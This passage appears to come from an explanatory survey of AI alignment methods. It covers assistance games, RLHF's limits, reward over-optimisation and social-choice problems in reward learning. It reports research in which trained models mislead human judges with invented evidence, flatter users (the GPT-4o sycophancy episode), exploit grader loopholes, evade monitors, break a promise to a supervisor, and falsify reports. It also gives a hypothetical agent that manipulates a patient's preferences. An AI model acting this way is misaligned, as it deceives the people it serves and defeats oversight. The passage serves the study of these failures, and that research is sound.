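The second doctor does pay a price, though, which is a week with 10 empty slots a day. Fickinger and colleagues' proposal relies on this sort of cost. Each person's total payoff becomes

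w × (reward from their own work) + (reward from what the machine does)

where w measures how much their own work matters to them compared with the machine's later actions. Suppose each person takes one action, the machine then takes one, and all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A misleading action costs a person at least w and can gain them at most M. If w is greater than M, honesty is best whatever the others do.

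A smaller w also helps. Suppose three doctors vote on three ways to run the calendars, with ties broken at random. One doctor values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one votes for the second option and one for the third. If the first doctor votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while voting for the second option makes it win and is worth 0.40. Now suppose each doctor votes by first working under an option, and that this period matters as much as the final result. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the strategic vote 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. Among all sets of values that add up to 1, the share that can make a strategic vote worthwhile falls from one third to one ninth.

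In 2016, pranksters took less than 24 hours to train Tay, a chatbot Microsoft had released on Twitter, to make racist comments. They faced no consequences for the messages they sent it. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences. But many people who have a lot at stake in a machine's decision have little at stake in the behaviour it learns from. A patient who calls the clinic once gains nothing from the call itself, so w is close to zero.

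Honest behaviour can also reveal too little about what people value. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it for themselves. Fickinger and colleagues suggest rewarding people for each option only the first time they choose it, so that they work down their lists and reveal a full ranking. With M options, the best possible total is then at most a constant times √(M log M) times the method's average total, which is a weak guarantee when M is large.

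### When the model of the human is wrong

What the machine learns depends on its assumptions about how people behave. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* how a reasonable assumption can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants A, but the robot gives A only a 20% chance.

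The human places a block at the side. The robot assumes that the human is just building, not signaling. Someone building A would always make this move, while someone building B would make it half the time. The robot therefore raises its estimate of the chance of A to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. It still considers B more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have been certain of B, so no move would have produced A.

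A robot that expects the human to teach would infer that someone who wanted B would have started on top, since that move can't be mistaken for A. It would therefore take a block at the side to mean A and finish the right shape. But a person who wants B and has never thought about signals might start at the side and get A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least leaves the human able to reach either goal. This helps people who work out how to signal but may confuse those who don't.

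Another reply is to learn the model of the human from data. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models. The two that treated people as near-perfect planners finished 96% and 97% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. These two models also produced the worst assistants. The team chose a model that combined imitation of real players with some planning, and it finished 44%. It needed only 18 recorded sessions with five people, but building a house from a visible plan is much more predictable than conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, which creates a gap between simulated training and actual use.

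### The cost of computing a solution

A machine that is unsure of the goal has to plan for every goal the human might have and for everything it might learn later. With 10 possible goals and 10 actions for each player, there are already 10^20 pairs of human and machine policies.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reduce it further for games in which the human can signal any goal without losing reward, as in the block example. The computing time then grows only with the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

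Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, found the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for games played over many rounds. The players' total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. The average shortfall from that level roughly halves each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists think are different are actually the same.

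This limit concerns the hardest games, and AssistanceZero shows that approximate methods can work well in a very large one. A more practical problem is that the guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too. The human has to calculate a good joint plan from their own past preferences and then carry out their half of it, which patients calling a clinic won't do.

### Weighing competing claims

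Assistance games specify how a machine can learn what each person wants, but not how much each person's wishes should count. Fickinger and colleagues assume that the machine should maximize the sum of people's rewards, which requires measuring those rewards on a common scale. In their voting example, each person's values add up to 1. At the clinic, a patient with chest pain and one due for a routine check-up would then have the same total to divide among the available slots, no matter how much more the first had to lose.

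Defenders can reply that the framework also works with other rules. Fickinger and colleagues mention one that maximises the reward of the worst-off person, and a clinic could choose that rule or another through a public process. The machine would then learn people's wishes and apply the chosen rule to them. This makes assistance games compatible with the view that disagreement needs an explicit rule, but also dependent on such a rule.

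## Does human feedback carry human values?

All four views rely on people's judgments, whether to score a model's answers, choose a voting rule, instruct an agent or reveal a goal. This works only if what people approve of is a usable, though not necessarily perfect, guide to what they value. But training makes a model produce more of whatever people approve of, which can turn a small gap between approval and value into a large one.

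Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traced possible failures to the human judge, the reward model and the policy. They called a problem tractable if better RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. They acknowledged that the distinction is not sharp. The table gives some of their examples.

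| | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | Careless mistakes, missing information, models that pander to judges' biases | Tasks too hard for people to judge, judges whom a model can mislead |
| **Reward model** | The cost of testing a reward model | Values that don't fit into one score, bad scores for unfamiliar answers, training that exploits errors in the scores |
| **Policy** | Answers that become too alike, weakness against deliberate attacks | Pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, a tendency to seek power |

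### Judges who miss errors

Some mistakes in human feedback are easy to trace. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it. A second camera angle would probably have shown the evaluators the error.

Judges can also overlook a benefit. Suppose a judge always values type A answers at 1. Type B answers are worth 10, but the judge notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. The judge then prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model would score A about 0.4 points higher, even though the judge's own estimates average 4 for B and 1 for A.

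Giving people more time to find errors helps only to a limited extent. In a study of summaries written by a language model, people with no time limit still missed over half of the critical errors.

Training can make errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about a long passage and to solve programming problems. People then judged the models' answers from before and after RLHF. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the model arguing for one of them. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

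| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

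RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. On the first task, judges ended up less accurate than chance. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

The programming result is less surprising. A pilot study had shown that people check code with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, and training produced programs that passed simple tests. The first passage result is more troubling because its reward model learned from people who had worked without a time limit, and their careful judgments did not prevent the problem. A tool that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception had been nearly perfect at detecting flaws planted by researchers, but it did no better than chance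 here.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and judges given an hour might have caught more. Judges can also get help from AI. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions from the same collection of passages. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers in front of a person who couldn't see the passage. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Persuasion is less dangerous when someone equally persuasive argues the other side, and in these debates a tool also confirmed which quotations came from the passage. Much of what people ask an assistant has no passage to check, but AI help looks like a real fix wherever there is evidence a judge can check piece by piece.

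### Approval that people later regret

The judges in these experiments wanted the truth but failed to find it. People may also approve of an answer because they enjoy it. Sycophancy is flattery or agreement that wins approval at the expense of accuracy. Casper and colleagues note that models are sycophantic even before RLHF, and that RLHF sometimes makes them more so. They add that in 2023 nobody knew how much sycophancy RLHF caused.

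In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 2 points lower on user ratings. Developers multiply the ratings by a weight and add them to the main reward. The honest reply leads by 0.2 points when the weight is 0.4, but the flattering reply leads by 0.2 when it is 0.6. If the starting model gives both replies equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the share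 of flattering replies from 12% to 88%.

OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good before the release. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to help because it measured whether people liked the model, and the new reward had trained the model to be liked. Casper and colleagues had warned that when developers use approval both to train a model and to evaluate it, the training and the evaluation go wrong together.

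Developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it by something other than human feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, each of these failures already had a test, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025.

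Written principles can supply the missing standard. For example, an AI judge with a rule against flattery can mark down a reply that most users would enjoy. But the principle has to affect the reward used in training. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the update.

Another repair is to ask people for feedback later. A patient who rates a booking agent at the end of a call may reward it for promising that a doctor will ring back tomorrow. By the end of the week, the patient knows whether the doctor rang. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed feedback in simulated shopping conversations. Ordinary RLHF produced an assistant that pleased customers at the time by misdescribing products, while their real gains fell. When judges saw a simulated outcome of each purchase before rating the assistant, training on their ratings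 produced one that served customers better.

Feedback given in hindsight works best when consequences are quick and visible. If an agent talks a patient out of a blood test, the patient may never find out what the test would have shown. If the outcomes are simulated, the simulator's mistakes become part of the feedback.

### Scores that stop tracking quality

Even if the judges never erred, the reward model would add its own errors. Training against an imperfect score for too long is called over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of it.

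Asking people about every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the large one scored the results. They measured each language model's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence.

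In the simplest method, best-of-n, the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality, meaning the large model's score, then followed

true quality = d(α − βd)

where α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the errors catch up. (This β has nothing to do with the drift penalty.) Quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at d = α/β. For illustration, the table takes α = 1 and β = 0.25.

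| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True quality** | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The smaller model's score kept rising past the peak, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls. Early on, answers that score higher are mostly better. Once the model has made the easy improvements, it raises its score further mainly by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

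Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. The penalty for drifting did little more than stop training earlier, and it did not give better answers for the same amount of drift. The experiment used a model in place of the human, which excluded human error, so these results add to what Wen and colleagues found.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues reported the same curve for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model but also get worse with too much optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because reward models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, developers should expect strong optimisation of an imperfect score to exploit its errors.

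The problem extends beyond human feedback. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a loophole, such as a score the model could tamper with or an evaluation it did on itself. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

Developers can penalise bad behaviour that a monitor flags, but monitors make systematic errors too, so a model can learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) instead uses the monitor to limit which parameters are trained. Training on a flagged answer changes only a small set of extra parameters, which developers delete afterwards. The monitor never affects the reward, so evading it earns the model no extra reward. Deleting the extra parameters reduced or stopped the unwanted behaviour while keeping the model's gains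 on the intended task. The main experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from the recorded work of stronger models gave a similar result.

So over-optimisation is in one sense built into the method, because no reward model will be perfect and enough optimisation will expose its faults. But developers can delay the point at which further optimisation makes answers worse, and collect fresh human judgments to check whether they have passed it. That works as long as people can still tell better answers from worse ones.

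### Models that aim at the grader

Training checks what a model does, not why it does it. In one experiment, an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A language model could likewise learn to aim at whatever its grader rewards. The grader, which scores the model's outputs, might be a set of software tests or a reward model. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell such a model from one that shares the developers' aims.

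Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

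grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it)

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed users, and zero for one that ignored both. Other versions replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The team also tested the measure on models they had trained to please one particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

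They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the documents described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before training on the documents, so most of the change came from believing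 that the grader rewarded honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to try to satisfy its grader, but it doesn't show how often RLHF does so. The run did not mainly train the model to please human judges, and the versions tested had not had pre-release safety training. The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it's a reason not to assume that every training run produces the effect.

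Why would training favour this habit? *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much one batch of training strengthens a behaviour under a common algorithm:

gain = k · p · A

Here p is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, A is how much better those attempts score than its other attempts at the same task, and k is a constant. A behaviour spreads fastest when it is both common and well rewarded.

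Suppose a trick works on only one type of task and appears in 10% of attempts at it. Aiming at the grader appears in 1% of attempts at every type of task, and both have the same advantage A. The trick gains ten times as fast if training uses only that one type. If training instead spreads the same number of attempts evenly over 100 types, the trick appears in 0.1% of all attempts, so aiming at the grader gains ten times as fast. With ten types, both gain at the same rate.

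The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which aiming at reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which researchers could use to test arguments like this one. If the argument holds for real training, it is a problem for developers, because more variety is the standard fix for narrow mistakes like the one with the coin. Moving the coin around teaches an agent to look for coins, but no change of setting separates a model that wants to help from one that wants a high score for helping.

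Punishing bad behaviour may not separate them either, because it could just teach the model which behaviour graders punish. OpenAI has reported a more hopeful result from using reinforcement learning to reward good traits in realistic conversations. The improvements carried over to situations outside the training data and persisted when people tried to undo them. But a model that aims to satisfy its grader would also do well on many tests of good behaviour. A stronger check would be to give such a model false beliefs about its grader and see whether it still behaves well. Researchers can now detect the problem in some settings, but they haven't shown they can reliably remove it.

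### From preferences to values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system could fail to act on people's values even if developers solved all of these problems. The system could fail even if the judges never erred, the reward model reproduced their judgments exactly, and the policy pursued only what they preferred. The paper objects to each step from a choice to a preference, from a preference to a score, and from a score to a value.

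Inferring preferences from choices requires a theory of how people choose. In the usual one, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(bU), where U is the option's value to the person and b is how reliably they choose well. With two options and b set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The theory treats mistakes as random, but real mistakes have patterns. For instance, people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and their answers change with the wording of a question. Choices alone can't reveal these patterns, because someone who pursues a goal well makes the same choices as someone who wants the opposite and always gets it wrong.

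Turning preferences into a score assumes that any two options are comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country, where they risk poverty, and a rich country without political freedom. They may prefer neither without finding the two equally good. If they were, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Experiments have found such gaps in people's preferences, and a single score can't represent them. A reward that adds up moment by moment also can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, unless the system records what it promised.

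The last objection is that people work out their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty, health or beauty, and a ranking leaves the reasons out. For example, two patients might both choose a Tuesday appointment over a Thursday one, one because Tuesday is sooner and the other because their usual doctor works on Tuesdays. If that doctor moves to Thursday, the second patient will want to move too, but the original choices don't show which patient had which reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in stages, in which people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh those standards against each other where they can, and only then decide.

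They conclude that developers should align a system with standards that suit its social role, such as being a good assistant, and that everyone the system affects should help negotiate those standards.

The first two objections are weaker than they seem. A crude theory of human error can still give useful scores if most judgments are sound. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that compact scores are useful, and that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Their case is stronger for an assistant that people consult about subjects as different as spreadsheets and divorce.

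A partial answer to the third objection is that reward models are language models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned from text roughly what words like "helpful" and "honest" mean. A reward model might therefore learn the reason behind a choice as well as the choice. Developers can also ask people for their reasons directly, as OpenAI did with its 1,000 participants.

Their alternative would still need feedback, because somebody has to judge whether a system meets the standard, but people would be asked a different question. A patient asked which booking agent they prefer may choose the one that exaggerates their symptoms, but if asked what a good receptionist would do, they may well say that a good receptionist wouldn't lie. Developers can make that change within RLHF by rewriting the instructions to annotators. The assumption that one number can represent everything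 a person values is harder to remove, because the reward model outputs only that number.

### Systems that change what people want

Preferences also change, and a system that learns from them may cause the change. Casper and colleagues point out that a question-answering model trained with RLHF could raise its ratings by steering people away from difficult subjects, where it scores lower. The model would not need to plan this, because training would strengthen any behavior that made people easier to please.

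Suppose a patient values an appointment with their own doctor at 7 and a same-day appointment with any doctor at 5. One agent books the patient's own doctor and gets a rating of 7. Another agent spends months stressing how much speed matters, until the patient values seeing their own doctor at 4 and a same-day appointment at 8. It then books a same-day appointment and gets a rating of 8. Training on ratings favours the second agent, although the appointment it booked was worth only 5 by the patient's original values.

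Developers could instead judge the agent by what the patient wanted at the start, but people often have good reasons to change their minds. A patient who learns that their condition is urgent ought to care more about speed, and an agent tied to their old preferences would ignore that change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to define alignment when preferences can change. Each either allows harmful influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

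Developers can partly fix this by testing whether users' opinions drift in a direction that suits the system, and by not training on ratings from long relationships in which it has had time to influence people. But they can't tell from feedback alone whether an agent persuaded a patient or manipulated them. Asking again later helped with the shopping assistant, but it doesn't help here, because by then the patient has come to value speed and may be grateful for the change. To object on the patient's behalf, developers need a standard that doesn't depend on the patient's rating, such as whether the agent told the truth about how much speed mattered.

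## Can one learned reward stand for people who disagree?

Annotators who pay attention, recognise good answers and say what they think may still disagree, and a reward model has to combine their conflicting judgements into one score for each answer. It does this much as a Borda count would, and in an idealised case the two methods are identical.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

In the idealised case, developers know the share of people, P(y ≻ z), who prefer answer y to answer z for every pair of answers. They can also give each answer any score without affecting the others. They draw answers for comparison from a fixed pool, and an answer's Borda score is its average win rate against answers from that pool.

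Training looks for the scores with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss. At the lowest point, neither raising nor lowering any single score can reduce the loss further. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues show that for every answer y this condition means

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry formula. The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is y's Borda score. The left side is the same function of the score for every answer, and it rises as the score rises. So an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had this equation in 1929, in a paper on rating players in tournaments.

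Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers equally often. Of these, 51 rank them A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| **B** | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| **C** | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A wins both of its majority contests, but B has the highest average and therefore the highest reward. The best-fitting scores put B 0.71 points above A, which implies that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the trained model gives B 99.9% of the time.

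Without C, A wins by 51 to 49. The gap is then only 0.04 points, and the trained model gives A about 60% of the time. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, yet adding it changes the winner from A to B.

### A compromise or a mistake

There is a good case for B, because nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank A last. A clinic that has to keep all its patients might well choose B.

Others find such results perverse. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people like blue best, but the Borda count picks red because everyone prefers red to green. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that the rule rewards bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average", even apart from any safety training.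 Bland answers may suit a question about abortion better than a request for a poem.

B is a defensible choice, but the process that selects it is hard to defend because its result depends on which other answers are in the pool. If we replace C with an answer D that the 51 rank between A and B and the 49 rank last, A's average win rate becomes 75.5% and B's becomes 49%, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. In the original example, B scores higher than A only if C makes up more than 2% of the answers drawn for comparison. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting rewards depend on how often each answer is drawn.

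Data cleaning can also change which answer ranks first. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects record which answer the majority preferred in each pair but not the size of the majority. The reward then ranks answers by how many of these pairwise votes they win, so A comes first.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defends RLHF by showing that it respects majorities under certain conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes these conditions as having a single evaluator label each comparison. That is common practice, but the "majority" for each comparison is then one person, who may be in the minority among users.

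### Near-duplicate answers

Because reward learning behaves like a Borda count, it is also sensitive to near-duplicate answers. Suppose 65% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 80% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 62.5% and B's is 57.5%, so A has the higher reward. If the pool instead contains two versions of C that people like equally well, A's average falls to 61.7% and B's rises to 65%, because B does best against C and is now compared with it twice as often.

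In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that standard reward learning has this weakness, and proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In the example, counting each version of C as half an answer returns A to 62.5% and B to 57.5%. They also proved that with such weights, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the other answers' scores, as long as people's preferences change gradually with the wording.

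Somebody still has to define which answers are close. "Come in today" and "Come in today if you can" differ by three words, but a patient with chest pain could die because of the difference. The weights also don't settle every case. In the example with 100 annotators, everyone ranks C directly behind B, as they might if C were a clumsy paraphrase of B. The 49 people who prefer C to A would then only be repeating that they prefer B to A, not showing how much they dislike A. But B would still win with the weights, because everyone would notice the clumsiness.

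### A unanimous preference reversed

In practice, one network scores every answer, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first, a failure that standard voting rules avoid. Their proof covers models that calculate reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, and it holds even if the data include every annotator's choice on every pair of answers.

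A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is a × length + b × kindness. 73% of people prefer longer answers and 27% prefer shorter ones, but everyone prefers the kinder of two equally long answers. Annotators make two kinds of comparison equally often. In the first, the answers are equally kind, but one is 1 unit longer. In the second, one answer is 2 units longer and 1 unit kinder, but the 27% still reject it because of its length.

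Both comparisons split 73–27, which the Bradley–Terry model fits with a gap of 1 point. The first gives a = 1, and the second gives 2a + b = 1, so b = −1. The reward model has learned to give answers lower scores for being kind, which nobody wanted. If 1 comparison in 100 is instead between two answers of equal length, one of them 1 unit kinder, and everyone chooses the kinder one, b rises only to about −0.7, because the other comparisons have far more influence on the fit.

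Real reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, so the theorem describes a simplified case. Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that the failure also occurs in richer models, and that weighting comparisons differently in training can prevent it.

### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 32% of people value A at 5 points more than B, and 68% value B at 1 point more than A. If everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks A 99% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so the overall split is 50–50. A is worth 0.92 points more on average, but the data look the same as if nobody cared either way. More comparisons of this kind would only confirm the split.

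In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much welfare people can lose this way. In their model, people value each answer between 0 and 1, and prefer y to z with probability σ(η × (value of y − value of z)), where η describes how reliably they choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could give people to the average value the method's policy gives them. With a distortion of 2, people might get only half the average value that was possible.

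If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

The proof uses an example in which one valuable answer is hidden among many ordinary ones. With η = 5, suppose about 5 people in 100 value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The other 95 value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. Comparisons between any two answers then split 50–50, so any method can only guess which answer is special. But the special answer has an average value of about 0.048, roughly 2.5 times the average of about 0.019 for each of the others.

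Nash learning, which trains a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time, achieves the best possible guarantee. Let U be the average value people get from a policy. Gölz and colleagues show that for any two policies x and y,

(win rate of x against y) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(x) − (σ(η) − 1/2) · U(y)

If x is the Nash policy, the left side is at least zero for every y, including the policy with the highest possible average value. So that highest value is at most (η/4)/(σ(η) − 1/2) times the Nash policy's value, which is the limit above. RLHF with no penalty for drifting picks the answer that does best against the average of the pool. That answer may not do well against the best answer, so the proof for RLHF has to compare it with the pool and then compare the pool with the best answer, which squares the factor.

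| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning, worst case | RLHF without drift penalty, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's worst case may be better than its upper limit, but for large η it is still at least about twice as bad as that of Nash learning. Both worst cases get worse as people choose more reliably. People who sometimes pick the answer they value less do so more often when the gap in value is small, so their inconsistency reveals how much they care. Someone who always picks the answer they value more makes the same choice whether the gap is large or small, so their choices don't reveal how much they care.

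RLHF can do much worse when it penalizes drifting from the starting model. Suppose 97% of people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Suppose also that nearly all comparisons are between C and either A or B. With η = 5, B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins 3.2%, so B gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the penalty keeps it that way, training can effectively only shift the model between A and B. It favors B, even though B's average value is 0.03 and A's is 0.19, and 71% of people would pick A over B. In constructions like this one, the loss grows exponentially with η.

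This worst case arises only when the compared answers are very different from the starting model's. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. When the two sets of answers match, RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers from the model in training, so the mismatch was probably small. The risk is greater for developers who reuse public comparisons of other models' answers.

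### Annotators who misreport

All these results assume honest annotators, but the 51 people who favour A in the first example could make A win by lying. If they rank B last instead of second, A's average win rate stays at 51%, C's rises to 50% and B's falls to 49%. This works if at least 48 of the 51 do it. Hired annotators have little reason to organise this, but users who rate a public chatbot, or jurors choosing a rule that will bind them, may have more.

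A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, shows that existing forms of RLHF are not strategyproof, including some designed for people who disagree. In the worst case, even one dishonest annotator can do unlimited damage. But with k annotators, any strategyproof method can produce a policy k times worse than the best one. The paper proposes estimating a separate reward for each annotator and using the median, which under certain assumptions leaves little to gain from lying.

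Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider what to do once developers have estimated each person's preferences (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). They prove that if each person's values are a weighted sum of known features, two simple rules are strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The first holds a separate vote on each decision the system will face and counts only which option each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. The second picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, which gives everyone a fair chance but abandons compromise. In the example with 100 annotators, the second rule would produce A 51% of the time and B 49%, although people might on average be happier with B every time.

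### What the impossibility theorems prove

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, drew a much stronger conclusion, that RLHF cannot align an AI system with everyone. The argument uses Arrow's theorem and a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen considered private choices that nobody else may overrule, such as the colour of a person's own walls. He proved that no rule that works for every possible combination of preferences can both protect such choices for even two people and avoid ever picking an option when everyone prefers another.

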